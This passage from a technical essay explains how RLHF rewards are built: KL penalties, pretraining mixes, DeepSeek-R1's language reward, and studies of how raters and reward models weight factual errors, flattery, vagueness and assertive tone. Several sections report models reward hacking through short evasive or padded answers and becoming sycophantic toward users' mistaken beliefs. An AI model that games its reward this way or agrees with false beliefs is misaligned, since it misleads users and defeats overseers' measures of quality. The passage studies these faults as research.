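One heavily optimized model had a KL divergence of 250 from the reference model it started from. Given a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ended with a profane demand for a policy change. It reused much of the same phrasing for unrelated posts. Over 48 tokens, a divergence of 250 averages more than 5 per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under this model as under the reference model. With β = 0.05,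 the penalty would have been 12.5 points, on a scale where even a 2-point lead is large.

Stiennon and colleagues report that the garbled summaries still conveyed the gist of each post. In these samples, the weak penalty damaged the prose more obviously than the content.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. Its experiments trained models against a proxy reward model, which was less accurate than the "gold" reward model used as a stand-in for human judgment. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the value of β. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

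### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

InstructGPT used β = 0.02, but reinforcement learning still weakened some of the model's older skills, including reading comprehension and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, added ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

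The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. OpenAI set its coefficient, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. γ and β are not comparable, because γ multiplies the log-probability of existing text, while β multiplies the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a new answer.

The mix reduced the performance losses on every dataset in the comparison. The model scored higher than the original GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible sentence endings, but still scored lower on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. People's preferences for its answers barely changed.

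OpenAI also tried raising β, but this cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Using GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the SFT model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining term also preserves the model's behavior on other text.

### How the penalty preserves errors

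The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) compares training with a KL penalty to Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This prior contains both the grammar and the misconceptions that the model learned earlier, and the penalty preserves them equally.

Suppose the reference model gives a popular misconception with probability q and the correct answer with probability 1 − q, and truth is the only reward. By the exponential formula, the two answers become equally likely when the truth weight is

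$$w = \beta \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This weight is 2.2β for a misconception with a probability of 90% and 6.9β for one with a probability of 99.9%. A weight of 2.2β would reduce the second only from 99.9% to 99.1%. The reference model's most consistent errors are therefore the hardest to remove, and lowering β to remove them also weakens the protection for fluency.

In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the supervised reference model's probabilities seem to predict quality poorly. When people compared two summaries from the larger RLHF model, they chose the one with the higher probability under the reference model only 47% of the time. The reward model's scores matched their choices 62% of the time. Length may explain part of this gap, because longer texts have lower total probabilities.

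Pretraining text also contains misconceptions, so mixing it in does not guarantee truthful answers either. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with the mix did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, though the other InstructGPT models improved.

### Training without the penalty

The early results came from GPT-3-era models trained with learned rewards. Some developers now drop the penalty for moving away from the original model when they can grade outputs against an answer key. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for long mathematical reasoning, argues that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so there is no learned reward model that might score nonsense highly. But an answer key checks only the final answer, so the reasoning before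 it can still become unreadable.

Without the penalty, the objective also scores all correct answers equally, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many. Under the ideal formula, a very small penalty would break the tie in favor of what Dymetman calls the filtered model.

Wang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty in their factuality training, where a language model checked the long answers, but kept the 0.2-point deduction for garbled text. On questions about a supplied document, the share of claims supported by the document rose from 83.6% to 93.1% for Qwen3-4B, while the average answer shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.2. They describe reward hacking through short, evasive answers but don't mention broken prose. A model can evidently keep its text readable without a KL penalty, at least when another term penalizes garbling. The experiment does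 not show how much dropping the penalty contributed to the gain in accuracy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a middle course. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and correct format, and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. With that coefficient, a divergence of 250 lowers the reward by 0.25. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not hold it close to the original model.

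R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests the switching happened because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages.

### DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

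$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek added the fraction of words in the correct language directly to the rest of the reward, so its nominal weight was 1. If a tenth of the words were in the wrong language, the reward fell by 0.1.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, but without it the model's reasoning mixed languages more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

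Other multilingual experiments found a similar conflict. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed the language-consistency reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that GRPO training gradually shifts reasoning back to the language that dominated pretraining. A reward for correct answers favors whichever language the model reasons best in, which may not be the user's.

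Developers can use sampling settings as well as reward terms to keep text readable. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text.

### Causally-Enhanced Policy Optimization

Reasoning can be easy to read and still have no effect on the answer that follows it. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward for causal coherence, which means that the prompt influences the reasoning and both influence the answer.

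The method, Causally-Enhanced Policy Optimization, scores three links: prompt to reasoning, reasoning to answer, and prompt directly to answer. For each link, it calculates how much a small change in the model's internal representation of the earlier text would alter the log-probability of the later text. It then repeats the calculation with the earlier text's tokens shuffled and removes the patterns that appear in the shuffled version, since these reflect length and format more than meaning. Without this correction, Qwen3-4B gained reward by writing answers that approached the 2,048-token limit.

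Each link ends up with a score S between 0 and 1. The total reward combines these scores with the answer's accuracy, a:

$$R_p = \left(w_0\, a^p + w_1 S_1^p + w_2 S_2^p + w_3 S_3^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The weights sum to 1, and the adjustable exponent p controls how much a high score on one term can offset a low score on another. At p = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. A large p makes the total follow the highest score, and a strongly negative p makes it follow the lowest. The defaults are p = 0.2, a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, and a weight of 0.1 on each link.

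The table applies the default weights to two invented answers, one with an accuracy of 0.9 and link scores of 0.1, and the other with an accuracy of 0.7 and link scores of 0.5. The last column gives Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on four reasoning tests after training with each p.

| p | Reward: accurate, weak links | Reward: less accurate, strong links | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
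| 10 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 46.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 50.7% |
| −2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 48.0% |

Before training, the model averaged 43.6%. Across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the better version of the method beat the best alternative, including the untrained model, by 2.2 to 8.2 points. The paper reports two scores for the default setting on Llama-3-8B, 50.7% and 49.4%, so differences of about a point mean little.

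The gains do not show that causal coherence always helps. The accuracy term was a crude measure of how similar an answer's wording was to the correct answer's. Training on it alone reached 43.8%, while training on the three links alone reached 46.9%. A better accuracy measure might have left less room for improvement. The method was also fragile, since removing any one link and raising the accuracy weight to 0.8 cut the average to between 28% and 32%, well below the untrained model. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking through longer answers. On a sample of 200 TruthfulQA questions, the method improved results only slightly.

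### Do fluency and truth conflict?

Fluency and truth often improve together. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people rated the RLHF models' summaries above the supervised models' for coverage, coherence and accuracy, meaning agreement with the original post. DeepSeek's final R1 model was far more readable than R1-Zero, but it answered almost the same share of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly (30.1% against 30.3%). It scored higher on AIME but lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%). This comparison is rough because the two models' training differed in many other ways.

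Rewarding fluency conflicts with rewarding truth when the model's most reliable way of reaching a correct answer produces text that people don't want. Language mixing is the clearest example. In such cases, giving readability more weight reduces accuracy somewhat, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

In other cases, fluent text merely hides an error. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The answer is well written but accepts a false premise, which OpenAI attributed to the small number of such prompts in the training set. Truth and fluency did not conflict here, since less fluent prose would not have made the answer truer. The reward has to penalize the error, which is harder when judges favor assertive text.

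A judge can detect such errors more easily with the source text. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a worker had been left off the week's schedule, but in the supervised model's summary she had been scheduled for the wrong week. A labeller who could see the post gave the summary 7 out of 7 for coherence and 5 for accuracy. The larger reward model, which also received the posts, scored the original summary above a version that swapped the roles of the people involved 97.2% of the time. For an open question about the world, the judge may have no source to check.

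## What a single preference score already values

In plain RLHF, the weights on truth, instruction-following and coherence are implicit in people's ratings. They depend on how much raters dislike each fault and how often they notice it. Researchers can estimate these weights by recording each answer's faults separately and using regression to estimate how much each fault lowers the rating.

### Which errors lower a rating

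*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports error checks and overall ratings for 900 outputs. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the outputs came from four language models and the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error, including refusals, factual errors, repetition and inconsistency with the prompt. A separate group rated the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

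The team then fitted a Lasso regression, which in its standard form chooses a baseline b and weights w_k to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \Big(s_n - b + \sum_k w_k\, e_{nk}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here N is the number of outputs, s_n is the average rating of output n, and e_nk is 1 if that output contains error k and 0 if not. Each w_k is how many points error k takes off the rating when the other errors stay the same. The last term sets small weights to exactly zero, and the paper used α = 0.01.

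Six of the ten error types received a weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt also lowered them, but much less. An honest "I don't know" would probably count as a refusal, so training on these ratings would tend to discourage that answer more than a false one.

The four error types with zero weight, including harmful content, each appeared in under 1% of outputs. If error types are uncorrelated, the Lasso gives no weight to an error found in 1% of outputs unless it lowers the score by about a full point, so the zeros do not show that raters ignore harm. The Lasso also shrinks the weights of rarer errors more. Crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2% of outputs and factual errors in 6%, so by the same calculation the weights shrank by roughly 0.5 points for refusals and 0.2 for factual errors. Refusals still had the largest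 weight despite the larger reduction, which strengthens the main result.

Refusals are also easier to spot than factual errors. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters earned £0.30 for each pair of outputs, at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than a minute and a half reading a prompt and comparing two outputs, too little time for most of them to check many facts.

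Annotators' overall bad impression of an output also affected how many errors they marked. As an attention check, the team included outputs written for a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance but were no more likely to be false. Annotators still marked more factual errors in them, which suggests that the regression may overstate how much real factual errors matter.

However, asking raters to look for specific faults before they score an answer evidently changes these weights. The people who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, and for almost every error type, their ratings followed the errors more closely than the other group's did.

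### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues next tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They collected 1,500 new outputs from models given hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

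The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' own count, authoritative outputs contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. Cautious outputs were shorter, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from about 60 outputs per condition, and the paper acknowledges that these checks were not strictly unbiased.

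Suppose that raters take one point off for each factual error they notice, and notice errors at the rates the table implies. An error would then lower the score of a cautious answer by 0.57 points on average, and that of an authoritative answer by only 0.09. Confident wording would therefore cut the effective weight of an error to about a sixth, even though the raters dislike falsehood equally in both cases.

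Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). The direction of causation is unclear, because good answers may sound more assertive. Either way, training on these ratings could make a model more assertive as a side effect.

The evidence that this happens is thin. Meta trained Llama 2 13B with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned its Command 52B on preference scores without RLHF. At the same quality rating, Llama sounded more assertive. But the models differ in many other ways, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere. The paper calls this result preliminary and says that a proper test would start from equivalent base models. Its analysis covers only the ratings, so it cannot show what a reward model or training algorithm would add. Command's results suggest that a model can improve in quality without becoming equally assertive.

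### Agreement with the user

Preference data can also favor sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then predicted which answer people had preferred:

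$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi_i\Big)$$

Each φ_i is 1 if answer A shows more of feature i than B, −1 if it shows less, and 0 if they are equal. The regression has the same form as a reward model's prediction, so each α_i acts as the weight on feature i in an implied reward. It predicted 71.3% of unseen preferences, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

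Answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases were more likely to be preferred, even when truthfulness and the other features were equal. This match was consistently one of the most predictive features, though its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The control for truthfulness relies on GPT-4's labels, so errors in those labels could explain some of the apparent preference for agreement.

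No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can greatly amplify an effect of that size. A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a weight of 0.24, which the exponential formula divides by β. At β = 0.05, fully optimized training would multiply the odds of an answer with the feature by about 120. Real training usually stops short of that, and other features also affect the answer.

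A larger audit suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used an AI grader to label whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered judgments in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

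The gaps also depended on the claim. For valid factual claims, they were 14.5 points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, they were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3, respectively. Much of the preference for agreement therefore appears where agreement is appropriate, but Chatbot Arena voters also strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships.

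Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of agreement with other features held equal, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared answers without controlling for differences in quality. Their results are compatible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on data that mostly reward appropriate agreement could still learn to favor agreement in general, though they did not train models on their data to test this.

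### Reward models that favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in reward models. They took prompts from factual question sets and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

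On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. But the researchers used different system prompts to produce the two sets of answers, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in length or tone.

The bias mattered when the team used a reward model to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. This multiplies an answer's original probability by

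$$N\, U(y)^{N-1}$$

where U(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median almost never survives. Selection therefore increases agreement when agreeing answers hold more than their share of the top scores, much as the covariance theorem predicts for training with a KL penalty.

Answers with a higher average score usually also get more of the top scores, but not always, so the team tested the prediction. They divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user's error had a higher average score than those that didn't, then ran best-of-N with answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others. A PPO-trained version of the second model also agreed with users'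 errors more often than the version from before reinforcement learning.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Counting how often agreeing answers win is not enough to predict whether a reward model will favor them over correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues show that if the logistic model fits people's preferences exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer wins.

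Suppose an agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating a correction in nine-tenths of the pairings and a 1% chance in the rest. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections. A few answers that people reject almost every time can outweigh many narrow wins. The gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured are win counts, so they don't determine how a reward model trained on those data would score agreement.

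Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not remove the bias either, because raters can favor whichever opinion the user expressed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistakes in those prompts. Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

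### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^{r/β} over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

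$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p\, m_1}{(1-p)\, m_0}$$

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^{−λ/β}. The odds return to their original value when e^{−λ/β} m₁ = m₀. If training would not have increased agreement in the first place, no penalty is necessary. The result, in the notation used here, is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

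Suppose that 30% of the reference model's answers agree with the user's mistake and β = 0.25. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while half the corrections have a reward of 1 and half have 0. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers and corrections, then m₁/m₀ is 54.6/27.8, or 1.96, and training raises the share of agreeing answers to 46%. Subtracting 0.17 from the reward for agreeing answers brings their share back to 30%. Subtracting 0.5, the difference in average reward, would lower it to 10%, which is further than the constraint requires.

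The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting model has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result of any model that agrees no more often than the reference model. By that measure, it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from RLHF.

The penalty is meant only to keep reinforcement learning from making a model more sycophantic, so a model that was already sycophantic stays equally so. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so the paper proposes a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Developers would still have to identify those prompts and detect agreement, which people often express indirectly. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

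Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, so its benefit over cruder corrections is unknown. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Their result supports the general approach but does not test the formula for λ.

### Vague, flattering and assertive answers

Reward models can also give some features more weight than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also rewrote the baseline answers, so that rewriting alone would not explain a difference in scores. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority choice with those of four reward models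 and three AI judges.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The vague answers replaced specific statements with many broad ones. This could make an answer harder to fault without making it more accurate, since a fact-checker can test little in a claim such as "exercise supports health".

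The pattern was different for flattery. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time and the reward models did so about as often, but the AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with these judges would have increased the weight on flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen that answer slightly more often (54.4% of the time), possibly because jargon accompanied better answers. But when the rewriting changed only the jargon, the reward models favored it far more often than people did. Averaged across all five features, the correlation between exaggerating a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

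The team then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. But for flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction, so correcting a weight requires knowing whether it is too high or too low.

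Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how often such features overturn a correct verdict. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, removed a feature from the preferred answer and added it to the other. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the answer people had preferred. The table shows six of the 18 judges and reward models they tested. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were correct before rewriting, and the last two columns give the share of those correct verdicts that became wrong after rewriting.

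| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Overturned by assertiveness | Overturned by flattery or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 83.9% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 83.4% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 75.8% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Model fine-tuned to judge | 66.1% | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 83.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
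| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 83.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but assertive wording reversed more than three times as many correct verdicts in the second model as in the first. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore miss a large bias toward confident answers. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models and reward models trained on larger, better-filtered preference data were generally more robust.

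Some of these reversals are probably noise. Across all 12 biases in the test, rewriting made 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, but it also made 291 wrong verdicts right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is a much clearer sign of bias. None of these judges is a current frontier model, so the percentages are more useful for deciding which kinds of bias to test for than for estimating how biased today's best judges are.

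### Do AI judges and written rubrics help?

An AI judge can follow a written rubric, which states at least some of the weights openly, but the rubric's wording can introduce new biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social-harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A developer who asked for social harmony might not have intended that, but could find it by reading the rubric, whereas finding the same preference in human ratings takes a regression.

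The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using an AI judge for the reward. They chose 20 values likely to favor sycophancy and wrote two rubrics for each, one that emphasized the value and one that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000 and was positive for all 20 values.

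This effect is small, given that the researchers had selected the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a rubric can change a model's sycophancy without mentioning it. The results were less encouraging for reducing sycophancy, since even rubrics that rewarded the opposite of supportiveness or harmony left inappropriate agreement only a point below the neutral level. None of these rubrics directly rewarded factual accuracy.

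Sharma and colleagues took the preference model used to train Claude 2 and began each conversation it scored with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. They compared this version with the ordinary preference model and with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers, and each of the three judges picked one.

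The request for truth helped somewhat, but the ideal judge did much better than the ordinary preference model. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer chosen by the ordinary model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. The ideal judge presumably chose sycophantic answers only when none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

Human raters had similar trouble. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose, without looking anything up, between a persuasive answer that supported a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Adding "penalize false claims" to a rubric would not solve this problem by itself, because a judge cannot apply that rule without being able to tell which answer is false.

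## How the weights are chosen and the terms combined

Developers who score each quality separately have to decide how much each score counts. Some search for the weights that rank answers best, while others average the scores equally or use a network to set the weights for each prompt. They can also set a limit on one quality or adjust the balance during training.

### HelpSteer2's weighted score

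Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a search of this kind at the chip company Nvidia. They collected ratings for 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts, most of which came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learned to predict the five ratings, and the team combined three of them into a "goodness score":

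$$G = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

The team chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. None of these categories focuses on factual claims about the world, so the search did not directly test how much weight factual accuracy needs.

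The table converts the weights into effective weights by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of the human ratings.

| Rating | Weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Correlation with helpfulness | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.498 | 0.43 |

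Coherence's nominal weight is more than half that of correctness, but its effective weight is less than a third. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so there was little room for scores to differ. Raters also agreed much less about coherence, so part of its small influence is noise.

Helpfulness and correctness act almost as a single term. A response rated one point lower on correctness loses 0.8 from its goodness score directly. Its helpfulness rating is typically about 0.94 points lower too, which takes off another 0.61. If coherence correlates with correctness about as strongly as it does with helpfulness, removing coherence would give a score that correlates at 0.99 with the original.

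This overlap also makes the individual weights hard to determine, because when two ratings nearly always rise and fall together, many different splits of weight between them rank answers almost equally well. For a larger reward model, the same search gave correctness a weight of 0.74 and helpfulness apparently 0.3 (the paper prints a comma in place of the decimal point). Correctness therefore had about 2.5 times the weight of helpfulness in the larger model, compared with 1.2 times in the smaller one.

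These effective weights are only a guide to what happens in training, because the standard deviations come from people's ratings of many models' answers, not from the reward model's scores for answers from the one model being trained.

### What happened to TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on example conversations and then compared several ways of training it further. The table gives the model's TruthfulQA score, which is the share of probability it assigns to true prewritten answers, and its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10.

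| Training | What determined the better answer | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.6025 | 7.96 |
| DPO | Human helpfulness rating | 0.6321 | 8.04 |
| DPO, then a further round | Goodness score | 0.6328 | 8.09 |
| PPO | Goodness score | 0.5629 | 8.13 |

DPO raised the TruthfulQA score by about three percentage points, while PPO lowered it by four. According to the team, DPO improved the score because the more helpful answer in a pair was usually also the more correct one, so the pairs taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones.

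They suspect that PPO lowered the score because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the model drifted in a way that hurt its performance on them. This explanation has two problems. The first round of DPO used answers to the same HelpSteer2 prompts and improved the score. The standard multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also never shows the model a list of options, so practice with that format should matter little.

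PPO might instead have changed the model's style, which would alter the probabilities of answers written in someone else's words. The weak KL penalty could have contributed. The team divided the goodness score by its standard deviation, which is probably about 2, and set β to 0.003. One point of correctness then added more than 100 times β to the reward, so under the ideal formula the penalty would have barely constrained the model. But the run lasted only 64 steps, which limited how much the model could change.

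The weights are unlikely to be the whole cause, since the second round of DPO used the same goodness score and left TruthfulQA results unchanged. But the two methods also differed in their prompts, starting models and settings, and the team did not try other weights. The experiment also does not show how the hallucination rate changed, because the team did not count false claims in the models' own writing.

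### Why correctness tracks helpfulness so closely

A correlation of 0.943 seems to conflict with the finding of Hosking and colleagues that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. Much of the difference probably comes from HelpSteer2's guidelines, which define "correctness" as being free of mistakes and covering everything the prompt asked for. A complete answer with one invented detail can get at most 2 out of 4, because a score of 3 requires no hallucinations. A true answer that omits half of what the user wanted also loses points.

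The lowest rating, 0, applies both to an entirely false answer and to one that does not attempt the task. If raters also give both answers 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, each has a goodness score of 1.8, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a fluent fabrication. The guidelines make an exception for questions that need internet access, where declining to answer should be rated above making up facts.

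The two studies also gathered their ratings differently. In HelpSteer2, the same person rated an answer's helpfulness and its correctness, so a good overall impression could raise both. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups for the two tasks and controlled for other faults. A simple correlation does not separate the effect of correctness from the effects of overall impression and other faults. HelpSteer2's raters also ticked boxes for incorrect and missing information, and a regression on those boxes would show how much of the correlation comes from truth alone.

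The quality of the rating work also differed. Nvidia's contractor had at least two people review each annotation, and the team and the contractor together discarded about half of all annotations. These raters were presumably more likely than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to notice false statements, which would give factual errors more weight in HelpSteer2's ratings.

Wang and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.853, in the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per answer. HelpSteer2 suggests that factual accuracy mattered more to raters once nearly all answers were coherent. Averaging several raters' scores would also have raised the correlation, because it reduces random error.

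If correctness and helpfulness ratings carry almost the same information, scoring them separately should not help much in ranking answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained on all five ratings with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-rating model 92.4%. However, a single helpfulness score is of little use to a developer who wants to raise the weight on truth. A separate truth score would help only if its raters judge truth separately from completeness.

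### Removing one label at a time

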